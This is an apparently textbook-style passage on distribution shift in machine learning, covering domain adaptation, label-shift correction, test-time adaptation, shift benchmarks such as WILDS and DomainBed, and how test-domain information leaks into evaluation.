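The minus sign requires a small change to ordinary training. A neural network learns by working backwards from its errors to compute how each of its internal numbers should change to reduce them. Ganin and colleagues insert a layer that reverses the sign of these corrections as they pass from the domain classifier back to the feature extractor, so the extractor changes in ways that increase the domain classifier's errors. Half of each training batch comes from the source and half from the target. When training ends, the developers discard the domain classifier and use the other two networks.

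The table shows accuracy on the target domain for three pairs of digit datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, MNIST-M contains the same digits over patches of colour photographs, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Source → target | No adaptation | Adversarial adaptation | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Computer-generated numbers → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
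| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |

These are large gains for a method that uses no target labels, though in two of the three cases the adapted model remains about 20 points or more behind one trained on the target. MNIST-M suits the method unusually well, because only the colours and backgrounds differ. Gains were much smaller on product reviews, where the adversarial network beat an ordinary one in nine of twelve pairs of product categories, but by more than one percentage point in only one. Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, compared six adaptation methods on 21 pairs of image domains and found that the gains shrink when developers cannot use target labels to choose the methods' settings.

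### Perfect alignment with every answer wrong

Adversarial training tries to reduce the first two terms of the bound but does not address λ. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed an example in which the adapted model performs badly on the target domain for this reason (*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, 2019).

Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is 1 above −½ and 0 otherwise. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is 1 below 1½ and 0 otherwise. A single rule, answering 1 between −½ and 1½ and 0 elsewhere, is correct in both domains, so λ is zero and the problem looks ideal for adaptation.

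If the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can do better than guessing.

| Domain | Input | Feature | Correct answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Target | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Target | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

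The label predictor trains only on source labels and learns to output 1 when the feature is above ½. Its source error and the divergence are both zero, so the training objective is fully met, but every prediction on the target is wrong. No label predictor can be accurate on both domains with these features, because at any feature value, the correct label for one domain is wrong for the other. The two error rates therefore always add up to 1, and the extractor has raised λ from 0 to 1. The bound still holds, but it now guarantees only that the target error is at most 100%.

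A different extractor, one that replaced each target input *x* with 2 − *x*, would have made every prediction correct. The target features would again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 1.25 would become 0.75 and 1.75 would become 0.25. Both extractors achieve zero source error and perfect alignment, so the developers need target labels to tell which one they have.

The pneumonia classifiers are a more realistic example of the same choice. Suppose half the scans at each hospital carry the mark. The mark is then already aligned across the two domains, so adversarial training does not penalize the model for using it. Since the mark also gives lower source error, the method would tend to select it over features of the lung. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) constructs a problem on which adversarial adaptation scores worse than random guessing, even though plain training on the source would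 have carried over to the target.

These examples may be contrived, and the success on MNIST-M suggests that real networks rarely reverse a domain in this way. But Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, found that the danger grows with the flexibility of the feature extractor. A simple extractor can align two domains in only a few ways, which tend to keep similar inputs together, while a complex one can match them arbitrarily. When they added layers to the extractor, the target error first fell and then rose, to 19.8% above its lowest value for MNIST → MNIST-M. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by limiting the extractor's complexity, but the right limit varies from task to task, and finding it requires some knowledge of the target error.

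Differences in class frequency cause a more ordinary failure. *Rethinking Distributional Matching Based Domain Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a source domain with 50% vehicles and 50% people and a target domain with 70% vehicles and 30% people. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the model must predict "vehicle" equally often in both. A model that is perfect on the source therefore predicts "vehicle" for 50% of the target images, although 70% are vehicles, so at least 20% of its target predictions are wrong.

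Zhao and colleagues proved a general version of this limit and looked for its effects in training runs on digit datasets with different class frequencies. Accuracy on the target rose for fewer than ten rounds of training and then slowly declined. Accuracy on the source kept improving, so developers without target labels would not have seen the decline.

### Correcting for changed class frequencies

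If developers have good reason to think that *only* the class frequencies have changed, they can correct for that directly. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to do this with any existing classifier and unlabelled target data.

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia and 5% of those who don't, as measured on labelled source data where 10% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 22% of all patients. If lungs with pneumonia look the same as before, and so do lungs without it, the two flagging rates still apply. The new share of patients with pneumonia, *q*, must then satisfy

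$$0.90\,q + 0.05\,(1-q) = 0.22$$

which gives *q* = 20%. The disease has become twice as common, so each source case of pneumonia gets a weight of 0.20/0.10 = 2 and every other source case a weight of 0.80/0.90 ≈ 0.89. The developers retrain with these weights. With more than two classes, the single equation becomes a system of equations, one for each class.

The method works only if every class in the target occurs in the training data and the classifier's predictions differ between classes. Developers can check the second condition on source data, but they cannot fully check the method's main assumption, that each class looks the same as before. If pneumonia stays at 10% but a new scanner raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 14.4%, the classifier also flags 22% of patients. The correction would then overestimate how common pneumonia is, and retraining would fit the model to that wrong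 rate.

Li and colleagues describe a subtler violation, in which the mixture within a class changes. If cars and motorcycles each make up half of the vehicles in the source, but motorcycles make up 90% in the target, the class "vehicle" looks different in the two domains.

### Adapting while the system is in use

Test-time adaptation needs no target data in advance. It updates the model on inputs as they arrive, usually in small batches and without access to the source data. One widely used method, Tent, updates the model to make its predictions on each batch more confident. If the model gives an image a 60% chance of showing a car, Tent pushes that chance towards 100%. This helps when the model's top predictions are mostly right, because it moves the boundary between classes away from the new inputs. If they are mostly wrong, Tent makes the wrong predictions more confident, and the changes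 to the model carry over to the next batch.

Over a long stream, such errors can accumulate until the model collapses and its predictions become useless. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) argues that standard benchmarks are unsuitable for judging long-term stability, and uses longer streams and strategic resets instead. A common safeguard is to train the model towards the predictions of a "teacher", a slowly updated average of the model's earlier versions. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested this on benchmarks repeated twenty times and found that it does not prevent collapse, because the teacher gradually takes on the model's errors. Keeping the teacher fixed did prevent collapse, and the adapting model still outperformed its teacher.

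The order of the inputs also affects how well test-time adaptation works. Most benchmarks shuffle their images, while a real camera records the same object in many consecutive frames. *ADVMEM* (2025) built a benchmark from video sequences that each follow one object, and most methods lost much of their accuracy on it. Testing a model that adapts during use therefore requires sequences of realistic order and length, as well as realistic images. A fixed model needs only realistic images, because it gives the same answer to an image wherever it appears in the test.

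Test-time and source-free adaptation sometimes make a model worse, and none of the 15 criteria that Ericsson and colleagues examined for choosing a model without target labels reliably prevents this. They think this will probably rule out practical use. The fixed teacher may help prevent collapse, but a model that remains stable can still make wrong predictions.

### Continued pretraining of language models

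Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. This pretraining needs no labels because the next word in the text is the right answer. In continued pretraining, developers resume the process with text from the target domain, such as clinical notes, court judgments or a language that was rare in the original collection. They often mix in some general text so that the model keeps its earlier abilities, and afterwards they train it again to follow instructions or do a particular task.

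Like the unsupervised methods for images, this uses unlabelled data from the target, but it doesn't try to make the two domains look alike. The model learns the vocabulary, abbreviations and facts that are common in the new text. It also learns the common errors, because the training rewards a likely next word whether or not the resulting statement is true. If doctors at one hospital habitually copy an outdated diagnosis from one note to the next, a model that predicts their notes well will reproduce the habit.

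Developers therefore need two different measurements after continued pretraining. The first is how well the model predicts target text that was set aside from training, which is held-out testing with the new domain as the source. The second is whether the model answers clinical questions correctly, which requires clinical questions with verified answers.

### Scoring an adapted model

Adaptation produces a different model, so the old model's score does not carry over. The figures that developers watch during adaptation, such as source accuracy or the domain classifier's failures, do not show how good the new model is either. Those figures were perfect in the interval example. An adapted model needs its own test on labelled target examples that the developers did not use for adaptation. The test can be fairly small. The inequality used for ordinary held-out tests gives a margin of about 6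 percentage points on accuracy with 500 labelled examples, and about 3 with 2,000.

Adapting a model also requires a sample from the target domain, which cross-domain testing does not strictly need. The engineers at hospital 1 could learn something by testing their classifiers at any other hospital, but they need scans from hospital 2 to adapt a classifier to it. The benefit depends on how well those scans represent future patients. Similarly, if the second city collects its night images in June, it will adapt the model to dry roads and short nights, even though its cameras will run through the winter.

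## How distribution-shift benchmarks are built and what they have found

A distribution-shift benchmark tests every model on the same shift, so researchers can compare models and training methods directly. In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) call the choice of test distribution the key decision in designing such a benchmark. Ideally, the test distribution is a realistic variation on the source distribution and differs from it only in the way the builder intended.

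### Four ways to make a test distribution

| Method | Example | What the test data contain |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the original inputs | ImageNet-C | ImageNet test photographs with added noise, blur or fog |
| Regroup the classes | BREEDS | Kinds of dog, fruit or appliance that are missing from the training data |
| Gather new data | ObjectNet | Household objects photographed from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds |
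| Use recorded domains | WILDS | Data from other cameras, hospitals, countries or years |

Applying corruptions gives the builder the most control, because the correct answers stay the same and the builder knows exactly what changed and by how much. But a model may perform well under these corruptions and still fail under the changes that occur in use. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, cite evidence that robustness to corrupted images need not carry over to a different dataset, and that one method improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

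Newly gathered photographs, as in ObjectNet, contain more natural variation, but many things change at once. The collectors may also introduce an unintended difference, as with the new ImageNet test set, whose photographs turned out harder than planned.

BREEDS rearranges ImageNet's photographs instead of collecting new ones. Santurkar and colleagues merged ImageNet classes such as Dalmatians, poodles and terriers into broader ones such as "dog", then randomly assigned some of the breeds to the training data and the rest to the test data. A model might train on poodles and terriers and then have to recognise a Dalmatian as a dog. Since all the photographs come from one collection, a difference in collection methods cannot explain a fall in accuracy.

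The grouping took some manual work. ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, which puts umbrellas and roofs together because both are coverings. Santurkar and colleagues rearranged the hierarchy by appearance and built four tasks from it, each with 13 to 30 broad classes. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. Retraining a model's last layer on the test breeds recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

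To check that the tasks were solvable, the researchers showed people training photographs from two unnamed classes and asked them to sort test photographs into the same two groups. People did almost as well with breeds missing from the training photographs as with breeds included in them. This is good evidence that the test photographs belong to recognisable classes, but it overstates the human advantage, because people chose between two classes while the models chose among at least 13, and most people have already seen some of the new breeds, such as Dalmatians.

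### The two settings in WILDS

WILDS takes its shifts from records of where, when or by whom the data were produced. Its ten datasets include photographs, medical images, product reviews and computer code. Every example has a domain label *d*, and Koh and colleagues describe the training and test distributions as two mixtures of the same list of domains:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

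Here *P*<sub>d</sub> is the distribution within domain *d*, and *q*<sub>d</sub> is that domain's share of the mixture.

In the *domain generalization* setting, all the test domains are new to the model, and its score is usually an average over the test data. In the *subpopulation shift* setting, all the test domains also occur in the training data, but in different proportions, and the score is usually the one for the worst domain. For example, on a dataset of online comments, a standard model classified comments as toxic or not with 92.2% accuracy on average. When the comments were grouped by the identity they mention, its accuracy on the worst group was only 56.0%.

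Scoring a model by its worst domain makes it unnecessary to know how common each domain will be in use. If a model is at least 70% accurate in every domain, its accuracy on any mixture of those domains is also at least 70%. This guarantee no longer holds if a new domain appears or if the data within a domain change.

Three of the datasets show how this works in practice:

- **FMoW** contains satellite images, which a model sorts into 62 kinds of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. The score is accuracy in the worst of five world regions, so this dataset combines both settings.
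- **iWildCam** contains photographs from 323 camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. The model names the species, and the test photographs come from cameras that supplied no training data. The score, macro F1, gives rare species the same weight as common ones.
- **Camelyon17** contains small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The model decides whether a patch contains a tumour, and one hospital supplies all the test patches.

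### Measuring the drop

A model may score low on the test data because that data is harder, rather than because of the shift. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and tested on North American ones. If the wheat in the North American fields grows more densely, the heads are harder to tell apart, and even a model trained in North America would score lower there.

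Where they could, Koh and colleagues replaced part of the training data with examples from the test distribution, trained a second model on the mixture, and scored both models on the same test data. Elsewhere they mostly used ordinary held-out testing in the training domains.

| Dataset | Score without the shift | Score under the shift | Drop | Comparison used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 | Same test images, model trained on both periods |
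| iWildCam | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | Held-out photographs from the training cameras |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 | Held-out patches from the training hospitals |

The figure for satellite images is the most convincing, because both models were tested on the same images. The camera-trap comparison is also reasonable, since Koh and colleagues randomly assigned many cameras to training or testing, and neither group should be much harder than the other. The tumour figure is the least certain, because the single test hospital may have harder slides and the score under the shift varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

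The satellite data also show why it matters to test shifts in combination. Accuracy differed between regions only when the test images came from later years as well, so a test of regions alone would have missed the difference.

### What training methods have achieved

Koh and colleagues compared standard training with three methods designed for data from several domains. CORAL makes the features similar across the training domains, both in their averages and in how they vary together. IRM trains the model to produce features for which the same final classifier works best in every training domain. Group DRO trains the model to reduce its loss on whichever training domain currently has the highest loss.

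| Dataset | Standard training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |

Only one of the nine results beats standard training, by 1.8 points. The clear success was on the toxic comments, where Group DRO raised accuracy for the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. The training data there already included those groups, so the method could give them more weight, which is impossible when the test domain is new.

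Later work on the tumour data suggests that the choice of starting network can matter more than the choice of training method. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, started from a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs and reached 94.7% with standard training, 24 points above the earlier result. The best of 15 specialised methods added only 0.8 points. The two studies also differed in network design, tuning and image processing, so pretraining may explain only part of the improvement. On Terra Incognita, another camera-trap dataset, standard training reached 42.6%, and only one of the 15 methods did better, by a single point.

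### The shifts that WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues selected datasets by three criteria. The shift had to substantially lower the performance of standard models. It had to reflect a real application, which they judged with experts in the field. The training data had to cover several labelled domains, so that a better method would have something to learn from.

The first criterion excluded several realistic shifts:

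- In a set of driving photographs, a model had to recognise which kinds of object were present. After training on images from all times of day, it scored 87.1% on similar images and 89.7% on images taken outside daylight hours. A model trained in New York scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California.
- A model trained on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 predicted the star ratings of reviews from 2014 to 2018 almost as well as a model trained on those later years. The largest difference in any year was 1.1 points.
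- In New York police records of pedestrian stops, a model's predictions of who was carrying a weapon were much worse for some racial groups and boroughs than for others. But a model trained only on the worst-served group did no better for that group, so the shift was not the cause.

These exclusions make sense for a benchmark meant to help people develop better methods, since a shift that does not lower accuracy leaves no drop for a new method to reduce. But they also mean that WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often shifts do harm. If a builder examines 100 realistic shifts and keeps ten that lower accuracy, all ten will show a drop whether 20 or 90 of the original 100 were harmful. Including the published rejects would not give a reliable rate either, because Koh and colleagues did not draw their candidates at random from all the shifts that occur.

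Whether a shift hurts performance also depends on the task. Koh and colleagues note that earlier studies of the same driving photographs did find drops in performance when models had to outline objects or mark their position. They suggest that recognising a car at night from its tail lights is easier than drawing an accurate box around it.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues looked for a pattern in where each method works. They divide the features of an input into those that determine the correct answer and those that don't, such as the background of a photograph. The second kind can cause problems in two ways. In *diversity shift*, a feature takes values in one distribution that never occur in the other. In *correlation shift*, its values occur in both, but their relation to the correct answer changes.

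Writing *p* for the training distribution, *q* for the test distribution and *z* for the irrelevant features, the two quantities are

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{S} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

*S* contains the values that occur in only one of the distributions, and *T* contains those that occur in both. Each quantity lies between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either distribution.

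The scanner mark produces only correlation shift. Suppose half the scans at each hospital carry the mark, and half the patients at each have pneumonia. At hospital 1, 90% of patients with the mark and 10% of those without it have pneumonia. At hospital 2, both figures are 50%. With or without the mark, the probabilities of pneumonia and of no pneumonia each differ by 0.4 between the hospitals, for a sum of 0.8. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.4, and the diversity shift is 0. If hospital 2 bought a machine that put a grey border, unknown at hospital 1, around 30% of its scans, the border would add a diversity shift of ½ × 0.3 = 0.15.

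Nobody has a list of the irrelevant features in real images, so Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which distribution an image and its label came from, then estimate diversity shift and correlation shift from the features it learns. They checked the procedure on Colored MNIST, a set of red or green digits whose colour is linked to the correct label. As they made the link in the test data more like the link in the training data, the estimated correlation shift fell steadily from 0.67 to 0, while the estimated diversity shift stayed at 0.

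Most existing benchmarks have mainly one kind of shift. Camelyon17 and Terra Incognita have mostly diversity shift, while Colored MNIST has correlation shift. Across four datasets with diversity shift and three with correlation shift, none of the 15 specialised methods consistently beat standard training on both kinds. IRM raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 29.9% to 60.2%, but the same paper introduced both IRM and that dataset. On the two more realistic datasets with correlation shift, the largest gains were 0.3 and 2.2 points.

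Ye and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that some methods suit one kind of shift and some the other. They gave a method one point for each dataset where it beat standard training by more than the error margin, and subtracted one for each where it fell short by more than the margin. One method, MMD, earned two points on the diversity datasets although its average accuracy was lower than that of standard training (69.7% against 70.5%), because a loss of 4.3 percentage points on Terra Incognita counted no more than a gain of 0.2 elsewhere. The division is still useful for describing a benchmark, because a developer who worries about misleading cues like the scanner mark learns little from a test that contains only diversity shift.

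### Tabular data

Banks, hospitals and public agencies often make predictions from tables rather than images. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 such tasks, each with a yes-or-no answer. They tested 19 methods, including standard tree-based models, neural networks, and methods designed for distribution shift. The table shows how far a well-tuned tree model's accuracy fell on five of the tasks.

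| Prediction | Training data | Test data | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil answers the next question correctly | Some schools | Other schools | 34.5 |
| Whether a person on a low income has public health insurance | People without disabilities | People with disabilities | 14.5 |
| Whether a hospital readmits a diabetic patient within 30 days | Some routes of admission | Other routes | 5.9 |
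| Whether a person has diabetes | White non-Hispanic people | Everyone else | 4.5 |
| Whether a worker earns at least $56,000 | Other US regions | New England | 1.3 |

Gardner and colleagues also required a statistically significant difference in accuracy before including a task in TableShift, so the benchmark, like WILDS, cannot show how common such drops are.

No method consistently outperformed the standard tree models. Some methods designed for distribution shift narrowed the gap between training-domain and test-domain accuracy, but mainly by lowering accuracy on the training domains. If a method lowers accuracy from 85% to 80% in the training domain and leaves it at 75% in the test domain, the gap halves without any improvement in the test domain. A benchmark should therefore report both accuracies as well as the gap.

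The drops were largest where the proportions of "yes" and "no" answers changed most (a correlation of about 0.7). Gardner and colleagues compared accuracy in the test domain with held-out accuracy in the training domains, which does not correct for differences in difficulty. If 90% of the answers in the training domains are "yes", a model that always predicts "yes" scores 90% there. If the answers in the test domain are evenly divided, it scores 50%, but a model trained in that domain might not reach 90% either. Part of the 34.5-point drop for new schools may come from such a difference in difficulty. Methods designed to handle changed class frequencies did not remove the drops, and often lowered accuracy in both domains.

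A model's form may help where special training methods do not. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, built test sets with only diversity shift from 40 datasets in which the answer is a number. They used a search algorithm to find a connected region of inputs that was hard to predict from the rest, then removed that region from the training data. A model that adds up smooth curves, each based on one or two columns of the table, lost significantly less performance than LightGBM, a leading tree model. Smooth curves plausibly bridge a gap in the data better than the steps of a decision tree. Because the algorithm searched for difficult regions, though, these results can't tell us how much performance a model would lose with an ordinary gap.

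### Models with unknown training data

All these benchmarks depend on knowing what the model trained on. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, may have trained on billions of pictures that its developer has never published. Lin, Bai and colleagues therefore tried to identify unfamiliar examples indirectly in *OODBench* (February 2026).

Lin and colleagues took labelled photographs from four public datasets, two of everyday scenes and two of city traffic. They used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each photograph matched the name of each object in it. They flagged an object if either model gave its name a very low score or gave the name of something else a higher one. Flagged objects are typically at the edge of the scene or unusually shaped. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions on whether a photograph contains a given object, 22,000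 about objects flagged by only one model's scores and 18,000 about objects flagged by both. Each question also appears in a negated form, so a model that always answers "yes" gets 50%.

| Model | Not flagged | Flagged by one model | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |

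The prompt also affected accuracy. When Lin and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini's accuracy rose to 73.5% on the hardest group, but GPT-4o's fell to 78.1% on the unflagged objects. These models are at least a generation old, so the figures do not describe the systems of late 2026.

It is doubtful whether the benchmark measures distribution shift. A half-hidden bicycle is hard to see even for a model that trained on thousands of them. Lin and colleagues compared similarly flagged examples with the training data for open models and found very little overlap. They could not do this for closed models such as GPT-4o, and they treated the fall in accuracy as evidence that the examples were unfamiliar. But difficult examples from a familiar distribution would produce the same fall.

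The results do not depend much on the choice of CLIP and BLIP-2. Replacing one or both with similar models changed accuracy by little more than two points at most. This strengthens the finding that these models often overlook inconspicuous or oddly shaped objects, though it does not establish that unfamiliarity is the reason. Such misses matter for a system that has to notice a pedestrian at the edge of the road.

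### What a benchmark score supports

A score on one of these benchmarks supports claims about the shifts in that benchmark. The iWildCam result is evidence about new camera traps of the kind in that collection, and the Camelyon17 result is evidence about one hospital. As with any test in another domain, the results extend to other shifts only to the extent that those shifts resemble the ones tested, which Gardner and colleagues acknowledge for TableShift. Averaging over all of a benchmark's datasets does not remove this limit, because the average depends on which shifts the builder chose to include.

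Comparisons between training methods are more reliable. If two methods use the same network and training data and are evaluated on the same test, the test's difficulty affects both, and a difference larger than the variation between runs is probably due to the methods. To keep such comparisons fair, Koh and colleagues keep a separate list for methods that use the standard networks and no outside data. They also supply validation data from additional domains, so that developers can tune their methods without using the test domains. DomainBed, an earlier benchmark for domain generalization, had shown how much of a method's apparent advantage can disappear when every method is tuned the same way.

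Even a fair comparison applies only to the kind of shift it was made on. Group DRO's gain of 14 points on toxic comments is a good reason to try it when a known group is rare in the training data. But it scored slightly below standard training when tested on a new hospital, so the toxic-comment result is not grounds for expecting an improvement there.

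## Whether the test distribution was really unseen

A benchmark with a shifted test distribution should show how a model copes with conditions nobody prepared it for. Keeping the test examples out of the training set does not ensure this. Researchers may know how the test data differ from the training data and design a method around the difference. They may try many settings and keep the ones that score best on the test domain. They may also start from a network pretrained on similar data. A test distribution counts as *unseen* only if it did not influence the design of the method, the choice of settings or the pretraining data.

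### Methods designed around a known shift

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it. It can often guess the answer without the photograph, since most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes". The benchmark VQA-CP is designed to expose such guessing. It groups the questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, by opening words and answer, and assigns each group at random to the training or the test part. An answer that is common in training for one type of question therefore tends to be rare in the test, and vice versa.

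Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that most methods published for VQA-CP exploited this reversal, whether or not their designers intended it. To show how much the reversal alone could raise a score, they wrote a program that answers without using the photograph. It counts the training answers for each type of question, inverts their frequencies and draws an answer at random according to the inverted frequencies. Suppose 90% of the training answers to one type of question are "yes" and 90% of the test answers are "no". The program then answers "no" 90% of the time and is right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases.

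| Accuracy on the VQA-CP test | Yes/no questions | Number questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, training frequencies | 25.9% | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| Best published result for each type | 72.8% | 31.1% | 47.2% |

The table shows that a high yes/no score on VQA-CP is not evidence that a method uses the picture. It doesn't prove that the published methods made no use of the photographs. The best of them answered 52% of all questions correctly, compared with 32% for the inverted program.

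Researchers could have noticed the problem by scoring the same model on held-out data from VQA-CP's training split. Most instead retrained their method on VQA v2, where opposite answers are about equally common and there is little to invert. Teney and colleagues tested their own method, which penalises a network for favouring the correct answer when it is given a random photograph. Yes/no accuracy on the shifted test rose from 43.0% to 83.9%, while held-out accuracy fell from 79.5% to 64.2%. When they retrained on VQA v2, the measured loss was only 1.1 points.

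### Settings chosen on the test domain

VQA-CP has no official validation set, so almost all researchers also used its test set to choose settings, such as penalty strength or when to stop training. Researchers throughout domain generalization face the same temptation, because they don't know which settings are right for an unknown domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. It introduces DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets, and uses it to compare standard training with eight specialised methods under three such rules. The accuracies in the table are averages over the seven datasets.

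| How researchers choose the settings | What the rule assumes | Standard training | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains | The test domain resembles the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Highest average accuracy when each training domain in turn is left out | All domains, including the test domain, come from one larger pool | 63.8% | 64.7% |
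| Highest accuracy on labelled data from the test domain | Such data are available | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No specialised method beat standard training by more than a point on average under any rule. Standard training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, including Office-Home (67.5% against 65.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, more varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning, but concede that other methods might gain from the same changes.

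Choosing settings on the test domain raised standard training's accuracy by about two points. It made a larger difference on Colored MNIST, the set of digits whose colour misleads the model. There, IRM reached 70.2% and standard training 58.5% with settings chosen on the test domain, but both scored about 52% with settings chosen on the training domains. IRM's advantage in this comparison therefore depended on information that a developer facing an unknown domain would not have.

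Domain adaptation has a similar problem. According to an earlier review that Ericsson and colleagues cite, many researchers have tuned their methods with the labels of the target test set. In their own comparison, Ericsson and colleagues tuned six adaptation methods and an unadapted model with target labels. The adaptation methods averaged 69.9% accuracy and the unadapted model 65.6%. When they tuned with accuracy on the source domain instead, the figures were 65.5% and 63.5%, so the benefit of adaptation fell from 4.3 points to 2.1. Domain-adversarial training dropped from 68.3% to 62.4%, which is worse than no adaptation. Some other criteria that need no target labels did slightly better on average, but identifying them required target labels.

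The difference was much larger for test-time adaptation on Office-Home. One method, SHOT, scored 59.1% when its settings were chosen using target labels, two points above the unadapted model. It scored at most 35.6% when any of the twelve label-free criteria was used instead.

Even under a fixed rule such as DomainBed's, researchers can still use earlier test results to decide which range of settings to search. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024), Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured the gain from choosing settings on the test data. On NICO++, a dataset of objects photographed against different backgrounds, the gain was 1.3 points for one group of domains and 0.5 for another. These gains are small, but so are most differences between methods in DomainBed. The gains shrank by 42% and 79% when a single choice of settings had to serve three test domains at once.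 Yu and colleagues therefore recommend testing every trained model on several domains.

### Starting networks that already know the test domain

Most researchers in domain generalization start from a network pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and many test domains also consist of photographs. Yu and colleagues compared training the whole network on the training domains with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Training only the last layer scored higher on Office-Home (67.9% against 65.5%) but far lower on the sketches in another dataset, PACS (45.9% against 77.1%). It generally did best where the test domain was most like ImageNet, so in those cases the score comes mostly from ImageNet pretraining rather than from anything the method learned from the training domains.

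Yu and colleagues then repeated the comparison of ten methods using networks pretrained on images without labels, and tested on more domains where the dataset allowed it. A method called RSC rose from seventh to second, and Fishr fell from third to eighth with one network and to sixth with another. SWAD, which trains a network to keep performing well when its weights change slightly, remained first throughout. The changes in the middle of the ranking are weak evidence of real differences between methods, since only 0.4 points separated second place from seventh with one of the networks. Pretraining without labels reduces the leak but doesn't remove it, because the network still learns from the pretraining images.

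Newer methods start from networks pretrained on web data and score much higher on benchmarks. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) split DomainBed's test images by how well the network had learned to match them with their labels during pretraining. Recent methods did very well on the images the network had learned to match well, but every method they evaluated struggled on the rest. Much of the progress since 2020 therefore seems to come from the pretrained networks.

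### Drawings in CLIP's training data

CLIP learns to match images with captions, using hundreds of millions of pairs from the web, and can then classify a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best. It recognises the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch far better than networks trained on ImageNet do. ImageNet's training images are almost all photographs, but the web is full of drawings. LAION-400M, the public dataset behind open versions of CLIP, contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the test drawings, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set.

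In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP without these images. For each test drawing, they found the most similar image in ImageNet, then deleted every web image that resembled the drawing more closely. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while a network trained on ImageNet with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs would reach only about 14%. Close matches explain about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. The researchers concluded that CLIP had learned more general features because the web data was large and diverse.

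That conclusion went too far, because deleting the closest matches to a drawing of a dog leaves drawings of cats and houses in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the whole domain in a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled some images by hand as natural or as renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. At least 6.4% of the images in the strictest dataset from the earlier experiment were renditions. They then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images and tested it on collections from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

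| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the web data | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

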